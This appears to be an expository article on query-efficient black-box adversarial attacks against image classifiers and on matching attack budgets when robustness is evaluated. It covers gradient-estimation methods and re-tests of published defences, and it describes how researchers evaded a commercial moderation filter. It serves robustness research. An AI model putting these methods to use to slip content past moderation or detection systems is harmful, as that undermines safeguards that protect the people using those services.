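# Query-efficient black-box attacks on classifiers and the matching of attack budgets in robustness evaluation

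## Adversarial examples, query access and attack budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In a typical case, faint noise added to a photograph of a dog makes the classifier return "cat", though people still see a dog. Researchers have studied such inputs for more than a decade, but neural networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

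An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage. Many attackers have no copy and can only send inputs to a service and read its answers. This is called a black-box attack, and each input, together with its answer, is one query. Queries take time and often cost money, so much of the attack research since 2017 has aimed to reduce the number needed. That number matters just as much when testing a defence, because a test that stops after a few hundred queries may find no adversarial examples where a longer test would fool the classifier on almost every image. A comparison of two defences therefore means little until the testers fix the attacker's budget.

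### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one score for each class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities or the raw outputs (logits) from which a network computes its probabilities. For an image, $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Many robustness tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers.

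The perturbation is the difference between the changed input and the original, and a norm measures its size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose four grey pixels have brightness values of 100, 120, 140 and 160 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker changes them to 104, 116, 144 and 156, every pixel moves by 4, so the $\ell_\infty$ size is 4 and the $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 8$. If the attacker instead changes only the first pixel, raising it to 108, both sizes are 8. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 therefore allows the small change to every pixel but not the larger change to one, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 8 allows both.

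The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may make. Papers often rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale the most common CIFAR-10 budget is $8/255$, or about 0.03, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by that much gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74. The same $\ell_\infty$ budget permits a larger $\ell_2$ change on a larger image, so interpreting a budget requires knowing its norm, the pixel scale and the image size.

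Norm limits are a proxy for the requirement that a change to the input not alter its true class. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that these limits match real threats poorly. A malware author, for instance, can make large changes as long as the program still works. They defend norm limits because robustness can be tested against a precise limit, and because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail against a less constrained attacker.

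Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the classifier must output a label the attacker chose in advance. In malware detection, the goal is usually to have malicious files classified as benign.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, give the score-based version of the problem, in which the attacker reads the classifier's scores. Start from an input $x_0$ that the classifier labels correctly as $y$. Fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and a query budget $Q$. The attacker must find an $x$ with $\|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon$ that receives a label other than $y$, and must do so in at most $Q$ queries. To steer the search, the attacker minimises the margin loss, which is the score of the true class minus the best score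 among the others:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x)$$

The classifier still returns the right label while the margin loss is positive, and the attack has succeeded once the loss falls below zero. A basic attack repeatedly proposes a changed image inside the budget, queries the classifier with it, and keeps it if its margin loss is lower than the best so far. It stops when the loss turns negative or the queries run out. Here is an invented run on a picture of a dog, with three classes.

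| Query | Dog | Cat | Fox | Margin loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | starting point |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 | keep |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | discard |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.05 | success: "cat" |

With $Q = 3$, the same attack on the same image would have gone down as a failure.

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the loss with the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If the target is "fox", the loss starts at 0.50 and reaches its lowest value, 0.29, at the third query, which the untargeted search rejected. An attacker who saw only the labels "dog, dog, dog, cat" could not have told that the second query was close.

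That attacker needs a different formulation. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, formulates the decision-based problem as starting with an image that already gets the wrong label, then shrinking its distance from the original while the label stays wrong. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a perturbation that raises the loss of a surrogate model, a network the attacker holds, and sends the perturbed image to the target, hoping to fool it too.

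Papers count queries differently, which changes the totals they report. Proposing one candidate may take several queries, so an attack can run for far fewer iterations than its query budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use "queries" for the sum of forward and backward passes through a model to which the tester has full access. A backward pass computes gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot request. Here, a query means one input sent to the target and the output it returns.

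### What the attacker receives

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. The terms "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" and "no-box" are unreliable shorthand for threat models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers often used the same term for slightly different assumptions. It is safer to name each level of access by what the attacker gets.

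An attacker with the full model has its parameters and can compute gradients directly. Attackers have this access when a recognition system runs on their own device, or when a network's developers have published its weights.

When an attacker has access to all scores, each query returns a number for every class. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, expect this access where a service has few classes, or where the attacker runs an encrypted model on their own hardware and can query it without limit. For example, in 2018 the company Clarifai sold a filter for indecent images that returned the probability that an image was unsafe. Because the filter had only two classes, that probability also determined the score for the other class. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, report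 that the filter cost upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack would have cost about $2,400.

Top-k access gives scores for only the highest-scoring classes. Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service with thousands of labels, worked this way in 2018, and its scores did not add up to one. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that the service usually returned ten labels. Suya and colleagues regard top-k access as the most likely setting for commercial services, but they found only one published attack designed for it.

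With label-only access, the attacker learns only the predicted class. Examples include a face-matching tool that answers "match" or "no match" and a spam filter whose verdict a sender infers from where a test email lands. Ilyas and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include photo applications that list several labels in order without scores. Descriptions of the same service can also disagree. Ilyas and colleagues recorded scores from Google Cloud Vision, but a year later *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) listed it among the services that return only a label. An evaluation of a live service should therefore state exactly what the service returned and when.

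Finally, the attacker may be unable to query the classifier. A malware author who cannot test files on the victim's scanner before the attack has to prepare offline and send a single file.

The level of access can matter more than anything else in the budget. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 throughout. When they could read the scores for every class, they succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, at a median of 11,550 queries. When they could read only the top class and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624. With the label alone, they succeeded on 90% of 100 images, at a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times the median with all scores. Later attacks need far fewer queries. Suya and colleagues cite untargeted attacks with all scores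 that often need fewer than 100.

Published score-based attacks sometimes do worse than label-only attacks, even though an attacker who receives scores could ignore them. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to read only the top score. It beat the previous best attack for that setting but still did worse than an attack that used only labels. A defence that withstands score-based attacks may therefore still fall to a label-only one, so a tester has reason to run both.

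Suya and colleagues also classify attacks by how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the target's training data, because an attacker with good data or a ready-made network can have a useful surrogate before making any queries. Carlini and colleagues apply a long-standing rule from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Although a black-box attacker lacks the model's parameters, the defender should not rely on keeping the design secret too.

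### Defences that reject inputs

Some defences are designed to make the classifier label perturbed inputs correctly. The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Other defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats a classifier with a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". This system is robust on an input if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon$. The attacker must therefore find a single input that the detector accepts and the classifier mislabels. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would score perfectly.

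Tramèr proves that, computing time aside, detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$. When the detector rejects an input, the new classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for a point that the detector accepts, and returns that point's label. If the input lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of a clean image, at least the clean image itself is such a point. Any accepted point the search finds lies within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image, so its label is right. The search is too slow for practical use, but the proof can be used to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at $8/255$ implies a classifier with 90% at $4/255$, when the best known classifier on CIFAR-10 without extra data reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors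 that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, which is a strong reason to suspect the tests used to evaluate those detectors.

Tramèr's detector checks each input separately. A stateful detector also stores past queries and acts when a new one is too similar to them. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the service cancels the account that sent the suspicious sequence of queries, so the attack budget includes accounts used up as well as queries. No such detector can catch a transfer attack prepared offline, because the attacker sends no such sequence.

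### What a failed attack establishes

A successful attack proves that the classifier has a weakness, because anyone with access can confirm that the changed image lies within the budget and is misclassified. A failed attack proves only that this attack, with these settings and this many queries, found nothing. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works. They calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases, so random trials cannot replace a determined search.

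Write $R^*(\varepsilon)$ for the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right at every point within $\varepsilon$. Nobody can check every point, so testers run an attack $a$ with $Q$ queries and report $R_{a,Q}(\varepsilon)$, the share of inputs still classified correctly afterwards. An input with no adversarial example nearby survives every attack, while an input that survives one attack may still have an adversarial example that the attack missed. Hence

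$$R^*(\varepsilon) \le R_{a,Q}(\varepsilon)$$

and the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. Letting the attack run longer, or adding another attack and counting only the inputs that survive both, can lower the figure and can never raise it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define the same gap in terms of loss and call it the model's obscurity to the attack. One source of it is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to an attack while adversarial examples remain nearby.

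Making attacks slower is different from making a classifier more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that if two defences are equally robust but one takes ten seconds to break and the other takes one, the slower attack does not mean robustness has increased. This is plainly right for $R^*$. A service that charges for queries or limits them may still benefit from the delay, but it can then only make a claim about the resources an attacker needs at a stated $Q$.

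Suppose that defence A classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and that an attack with 500 queries per image makes it misclassify 300 of those. The attack success rate is 33%, measured over the 900 correctly classified images, and robust accuracy is 60%, measured over all 1,000. Another team tests defence B with 5,000 queries per image and reports 45% robust accuracy. A's higher figure may be due to its smaller query budget. If 5,000 queries would make A misclassify 600 of the 900 images, its robust accuracy at that budget would be 30%, lower than B's. A success-versus-queries curve, which plots the attack success rate against the number of queries allowed, would have shown whether the success rate against A was still rising when the test stopped.

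Such reversals happen in practice. Uesato and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test PixelDefend, a defence that cleans each image before classifying it. PixelDefend had 75% accuracy under its original type of evaluation, compared with 47% for adversarial training. Under stronger attacks, its accuracy fell below 10%, while the bound for adversarial training barely changed.

Matching query counts is not enough to make two tests comparable. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that one undefended network lost 0.232 of its accuracy under one attack and 0.055 under another at the same nominal $\varepsilon$. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) ranks models only when they share the same task, norm, perturbation budget, attack settings, test inputs and scoring rule. Even then, the ranking may hold only at that budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied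 $\varepsilon$ under the $\ell_2$ norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

Even two well-matched upper bounds on robustness don't establish which defence is more robust, since a better attack might hurt one more than the other. That would require a proven lower bound for one defence above the measured upper bound for the other. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 the provable methods certified far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have, and their guarantees covered only the inputs checked. Most comparisons therefore rest on attacks, and the reliability of the resulting ranking depends on how thoroughly the top-ranked defence was attacked.

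## 2017 to 2019: estimating gradients from returned scores

Before 2017, researchers commonly thought that hiding a model made it hard to attack. The strongest attacks followed the gradient of the loss, which can't be calculated without the network's parameters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) wrote in *ZOO* that such attacks "cannot be used in practice" because most real systems keep their internals secret.

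The known way around this was a transfer attack, which used a surrogate trained on the target's outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes surrogates with over 100,000 parameters that needed only 2,000 labels from the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used 800 queries and reached misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google.

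Those classifiers handled small tasks. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service let customers train a model on their own data, and that the attackers had used datasets such as MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. Transfer worked much less well on harder targets. In an earlier attack on Clarifai that Ilyas and colleagues cite, only 18% of targeted examples transferred. Chen and colleagues gave their surrogate the same architecture as the target, yet its best targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.5%. Their own attack, which used no surrogate and estimated the gradient from the target's scores, reached 96.8% in the same test.

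### Measuring a gradient with queries

The gradient of the loss, written $g$, gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute $g$ with one backward pass. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the margin loss fastest, moves the image back within the perturbation budget if the step took it outside, and repeats.

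An attacker who sees scores can measure the same rates of change from outside. Let $e_i$ be a change of size 1 to the $i$-th number alone, and let $h$ be small. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(x \pm h e_i) = \mathcal{L}(x) \pm h g_i + \frac{h^2}{2} H_{ii} + O(h^3)$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative. Subtracting the "minus" version from the "plus" version removes both $\mathcal{L}(x)$ and the second-derivative term, which leaves the two-sided finite difference:

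$$g_i \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The error of a symmetric difference, which compares $\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i)$ with $\mathcal{L}(x - h e_i)$, shrinks with $h^2$. Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 lowers the margin loss to 0.297, and darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss to 0.303. The slope is then $-0.006/0.02 = -0.3$, so the attacker should brighten that pixel. A one-sided difference, which compares $\mathcal{L}(x + h e_i)$ with $\mathcal{L}(x)$, needs about half the queries, but its error shrinks only with $h$.

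The difficulty is the number of pixels. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that many of these papers attack, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, so its input has $299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ numbers. Estimating one full gradient, at two queries per number, takes 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues put the time per query at tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. Even at ten milliseconds, one gradient would take about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, one gradient would have cost nearly $1,300.

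### How ZOO reduced the cost

ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attack minimises $\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x)$, where $f$ is a version of the margin loss that stops at zero once the attack has succeeded and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack therefore has no fixed $\varepsilon$. It looks for a misclassified image and then tries to bring it closer to the original.

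ZOO calculates the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities. A trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, so a rival class can become ten times more likely without visibly changing the raw scores, but the change is clear in the logarithms. A network turns its logits $z$ into probabilities by $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so $\log p_y - \log p_t = z_y - z_t$. The attacker can therefore calculate the exact difference between two logits from the two returned probabilities, even though the service never returned the logits.

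The largest saving comes from not computing full gradients. ZOO picks 128 coordinates at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, updates only those coordinates, and picks again. For large images, Chen and colleagues added further economies:

- The attack searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image, which reduces the number of coordinates from 268,203 to 3,072.
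- If progress stalls, the attack moves to a finer grid of 64 by 64 pixels and later 128 by 128. A coarse grid is quick to search but may contain no adversarial example.
- On the finer grids, the attack samples more often from regions where earlier steps changed the pixels most, which tend to lie on the main object.

Chen and colleagues tested the progression from coarse to fine grids on one deliberately hard image, a bagel that Inception-v3 labelled with 97.0% confidence. The target class was "grand piano", which started at 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the progression, the attack failed within its 20,000 iterations. Without the sampling of important regions, it still succeeded, but about 2,200 iterations later. One image cannot show how much each technique reduces the number of queries in general, but the failure suggests that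 the number of coordinates was the main obstacle.

### Random directions: NES and SPSA

An attacker can take a finite difference over every pixel at once, rather than a single pixel, by changing the image in a random pattern $u$ and measuring how the loss changes. Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimising functions without derivatives.

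NES works with the average loss over a cloud of images around $x$. Each image in the cloud is $\theta = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ holds $d$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is small. If $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the density of the cloud, the gradient of the average is

$$\nabla_x \int \mathcal{L}(\theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \int \mathcal{L}(\theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x + \sigma u)\, u\right]$$

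because $\nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x) = u/\sigma$ for a normal distribution. The last expression contains no derivative of the classifier. The attacker can estimate it by drawing patterns, querying the classifier, and averaging the patterns weighted by their losses.

Sampling in pairs makes the average far less noisy. For every $u$ the attacker also tries $-u$, which gives the estimate

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \sigma u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

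at a cost of $2n$ queries. Ilyas and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.001$. With a loss of about 0.3, each unpaired sample would add roughly $300u$ to the total, almost all of it noise from the level of the loss. Subtraction removes that level and leaves only the change along $u$.

The attacker then takes a projected step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x_t - \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\hat{g}_t)\right)$$

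Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every number to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The update uses the sign of the estimated gradient because, when the only limit is on the largest change to any pixel, moving every pixel by the full amount lowers a linear loss fastest. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, so their median targeted attack on ImageNet, at 11,550 queries, took about 231 steps.

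They also adapted NES to services that return scores for only a few top classes. This version starts from a photograph of the target class, so that the target's score is visible from the first query. It then alternates between moving the image closer to the picture to be misclassified and raising the target's score, taking smaller steps whenever the target drops off the returned list. Against Google Cloud Vision, they started from a photograph of a dog and ended with an image that looked like a group of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.1, twice the one in their ImageNet tests. The demonstration used only one image, so it gives no success rate.

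Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), from 1992, is a closely related method. Uesato and colleagues used it to test published defences, drawing each entry of the pattern as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The general SPSA formula divides by each entry, which would be unstable for normal draws near zero. Dividing by $\pm 1$ gives the same result as multiplying by it, so the paired formula above applies unchanged. Uesato and colleagues consider the choice between such methods fairly unimportant for testing, since each gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

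### Why a very poor estimate still works

It is possible to calculate how good these estimates are when the loss is linear, a fair approximation over short distances. The paired difference then equals $u_i \cdot g$ exactly, so

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i \cdot g)\, u_i$$

The useful measure is the cosine of the angle between $\hat{g}$ and $g$, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. On average $\hat{g} \cdot g = \|g\|^2$. The average squared length of $\hat{g}$ has two parts. Each of the $n$ terms pairs with itself and contributes $(d+2)\|g\|^2$, and each of the $n(n-1)$ pairings of different terms contributes $\|g\|^2$. Hence

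$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{g}\|^2 = \frac{n(d+2) + n(n-1)}{n^2}\,\|g\|^2 = \frac{n + d + 1}{n}\,\|g\|^2$$

and, replacing each quantity by its average,

$$\cos(\hat{g}, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{n + d + 1}}$$

For SPSA's patterns of $\pm 1$, the same calculation gives $n + d - 1$ in the denominator, which makes no practical difference.

With 100 directions on a 299 by 299 colour image, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.019, which puts them within 1.2 degrees of a right angle. On a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, the same number of directions gives a cosine of about 0.18. To keep the cosine constant, the attacker must increase $n$ in proportion to $d$, and a cosine of 0.5 on the larger image would take about 89,000 directions. Random patterns alone therefore don't remove the effect of dimension, but they let the attacker act on a little information about the gradient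 before collecting all of it.

Stepping along a poor gradient estimate is better than waiting for an exact one because useful movement accumulates faster than error. Each such step makes about 1.9% of the progress of an equally long step along the true gradient, but it takes 200 queries instead of 536,406. The attacker can therefore take about 2,680 poor steps with the queries needed for one exact gradient. On a linear loss, these steps together make 52 times the progress of one exact step of that length. Their sideways parts point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps, which is also about 52. The total movement then has a cosine of about 0.7 with the true gradient. Real losses curve, which gives small steps a further advantage because an exact gradient would soon be out of date.

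The perturbation budget also leaves a lot of room for movement in directions that don't help the attack. Changing every number in the image by 0.05 produces an $\ell_2$ distance of about 25.9. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, an attack with full access to Inception-v3 needed an average $\ell_2$ distance of only 0.37. On a linear approximation, a perturbation that uses the whole $\ell_\infty$ budget needs a cosine of about 0.014 with the ideal direction to move 0.37 along it.

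Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) support this with an experiment in *Prior Convictions*. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with a single step of size 0.05, giving a random 20% of the coordinates the correct sign and choosing the other signs at random. More than 60% of the images were misclassified. That direction is much better than one NES estimate, but the attack took only one step.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still treats gradient estimation as one of the two standard kinds of score-based attack, and proves a convergence bound under weak assumptions about the loss. For an undefended classifier, with the other constants fixed, the bound guarantees a given level of convergence only after a number of steps that grows with $d^3$, where $d$ is the input dimension. That many steps is enough even in the worst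 case, and the attacks above did far better on real networks.

### Bandits: using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry asked whether any method could beat NES with the same number of queries. They argue that NES gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, which is the best possible without prior knowledge of the gradient. Their formal bound is too loose to prove that the two estimates are close at realistic sizes. For 100 queries on 300,000 coordinates, it allows a gap of $\tfrac{5}{4}\|g\|^2$, which is more than the largest gap that could occur. The claim is still plausible, because random patterns in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the two methods give identical estimates when the patterns are perpendicular.

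If NES is close to the best an attacker can do without prior knowledge, doing much better requires such knowledge. The Bandits attack is named after a family of problems in which a player learns only the result of the move just made. It uses two facts about images and networks.

The gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. In NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. NES discards each estimate after use, so it repeatedly spends queries on nearly the same information.

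Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can treat a square tile of pixels as one coordinate. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used tiles six pixels wide, which cut the number of coordinates about 36-fold, to roughly 7,500. By the formula above, an estimate from 100 directions would then have a cosine of about 0.12 with the tiled gradient, six times the value without tiling, although tiling loses some of the true gradient's fine detail.

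The attack keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient of the classification loss, which it tries to raise. In each round, it draws a random pattern $u$ on the tiles and forms two variants of the guess, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$. It queries the classifier with the image moved a short way along each variant, and shifts $v$ towards the one that raised the loss more:

$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\, \frac{\mathcal{J}(x + \rho(v + \delta u)) - \mathcal{J}(x + \rho(v - \delta u))}{\delta \rho}\, u$$

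Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the classification loss and $\rho$ is the length of the trial movement. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a related update keeps each entry of $v$ between $-1$ and $1$. The attack then moves the image along $v$ and carries $v$ into the next round. It uses two queries per update, while the NES attack in the same comparison used 100 per $\ell_\infty$ step.

The comparison used 10,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the failure rates were 34.4% and 15.5%. On the images where NES succeeded, NES used an average of 1,735 queries and Bandits 703 under $\ell_\infty$, and 2,938 and 999 under $\ell_2$. The $\ell_2$ saving is described as fivefold in the paper's text, but the averages in its table differ by a factor of 2.9.

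On VGG16, another ImageNet network, however, Bandits failed more often than NES under $\ell_2$, on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had tuned both attacks on Inception-v3 and kept the same settings, so the result may reflect poor tuning. A tester who reuses settings from another network may likewise underestimate an attack.

### Grouped pixels and a live moderation service

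Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) stayed closer to ordinary finite differences in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. They divided the input values into random groups of eight, moved each group together, and assigned the measured slope to every member. A CIFAR-10 image has 384 groups, so estimating a gradient at two queries per group takes 768 queries instead of 6,144. In another version, the attacker uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation in images that resemble the target's training data, then measures slopes along those patterns.

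On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, ten steps with full finite differences succeeded on every image and used 61,440 queries per image. Ten steps with random groups succeeded on 99.0% of images and used 7,680 queries per image. With the same number of queries, SPSA succeeded on 88.0%. Bhagoji and colleagues found SPSA very sensitive to its two step sizes, so some of this difference may again come from tuning.

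Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked two moderation models that Clarifai was selling. Against the filter for indecent images, their attack succeeded on 20 of 21 sampled images (95.2%), using around 200 queries and about a minute per image. Against the broader moderation model, they altered a photograph of drugs and a syringe that the service had labelled "drug" with full confidence. After 197 queries, the service labelled the altered photograph "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although the drugs were still clearly visible. The $\ell_\infty$ budget for that image was 16, twice the budget used for CIFAR-10. They chose the images themselves, and 21 is too few for a reliable success rate, but the test shows that a paying customer could fool a working moderation service without knowing anything about its training data.

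They tested one countermeasure, rounding the probabilities to two decimal places, on their own undefended networks. The attack's success rate fell to at most 28.0%. A small change to the image often leaves a rounded score unchanged, so the measured slope is zero. However, they kept the attack's settings the same, and an attacker who noticed the rounding could try larger changes.

### Published results and their query caps

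All of the figures below are historical. Attacks based on random search and on surrogates have since reduced the numbers considerably.

| Attack | Test | Query limit per image | Success rate | Queries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | ImageNet, untargeted, no fixed $\varepsilon$ | about 384,000 | 88.9% | not reported |
| NES | ImageNet, targeted, $\ell_\infty$ | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
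| NES | ImageNet, untargeted, $\ell_\infty$ | 10,000 | 77.8% | mean 1,735 |
| Bandits | ImageNet, untargeted, $\ell_\infty$ | 10,000 | 95.4% | mean 1,117 |
| Grouped finite differences | CIFAR-10, untargeted, $\ell_\infty$ | 7,680 | 99.0% | 7,680 |

Chen and colleagues capped ZOO at 1,500 iterations. The query limit in the table assumes that each iteration uses two queries for each of 128 coordinates. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that ZOO uses about 510,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10.

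Only the third and fourth rows support a direct comparison. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but they did not compare the attacks directly, partly because ZOO minimises an $\ell_2$ distance while NES works within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. The conditions also matter when comparing the two NES rows, since NES had a lower success rate on the easier, untargeted task, where its query cap was 100 times smaller.

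Average query counts over successful attacks can mislead even when the conditions match. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry also tested a version of Bandits that reuses the previous gradient but has no tiles. Under $\ell_\infty$, it failed on about half as many images as NES but averaged slightly more queries per success, at 1,781. Its extra successes came on images that NES could not break within 10,000 queries, and these took more queries, which raised its average. On the images that NES did break, it averaged 1,214 queries.

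Using fewer queries can also hide a weakness in a defended model. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples from a single-step attack. Full finite differences succeeded on 76.5% of images, using 62,720 queries per image. Estimating gradients over random groups of eight pixels took 8,000 queries but succeeded on only 27.5%. On an undefended MNIST network with the same architecture, grouping reduced success only from 100% to 98.4%. A tester who checked the grouped attack on the undefended network would have seen little loss of success, and would then have greatly overestimated the defence.

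## 2017 to 2020: stronger tests overturn early robustness claims

From 2017 to 2020, four studies re-tested about thirty published defences and found most far weaker than their papers had reported. Few of the original tests had used a strong attack designed for the specific defence. The re-tests mostly assumed an attacker with full access to the model, so they did not focus on reducing queries. Query-based attacks still mattered because they can work where gradients are useless, and so could show when a gradient-based test had overstated a defence's robustness.

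### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Much of the earlier evidence for these methods came from two weak attacks. Fast gradient sign takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and JSMA changes a small number of pixels. The detectors did well against both. One that uses the outputs of the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of such attacks, and one based on random changes to the network caught 96%.

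Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack of their own, which takes many gradient steps to search for the closest image that receives a chosen wrong label. They first attacked the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Where that failed, they attacked the classifier and the detector together. The table gives average $\ell_2$ distances from the original image, before and after adding the defence.

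| Detection method | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack that also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | 98.5% detected | all succeed, distance 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network (MNIST) | 98% detected | all succeed, 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, 28% false alarms | evades detection, 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Unusual principal components of the image | detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evades detection |
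| Classifier restricted to the main principal components (MNIST) | not reported | less robust than an ordinary undefended network |
| Principal components of inner layers (MNIST) | 62% detected, 37% false alarms | not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | not detected, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | not needed |
| Density of last-layer features | detected on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | evades detection on MNIST, 2.05 → 3.81 |
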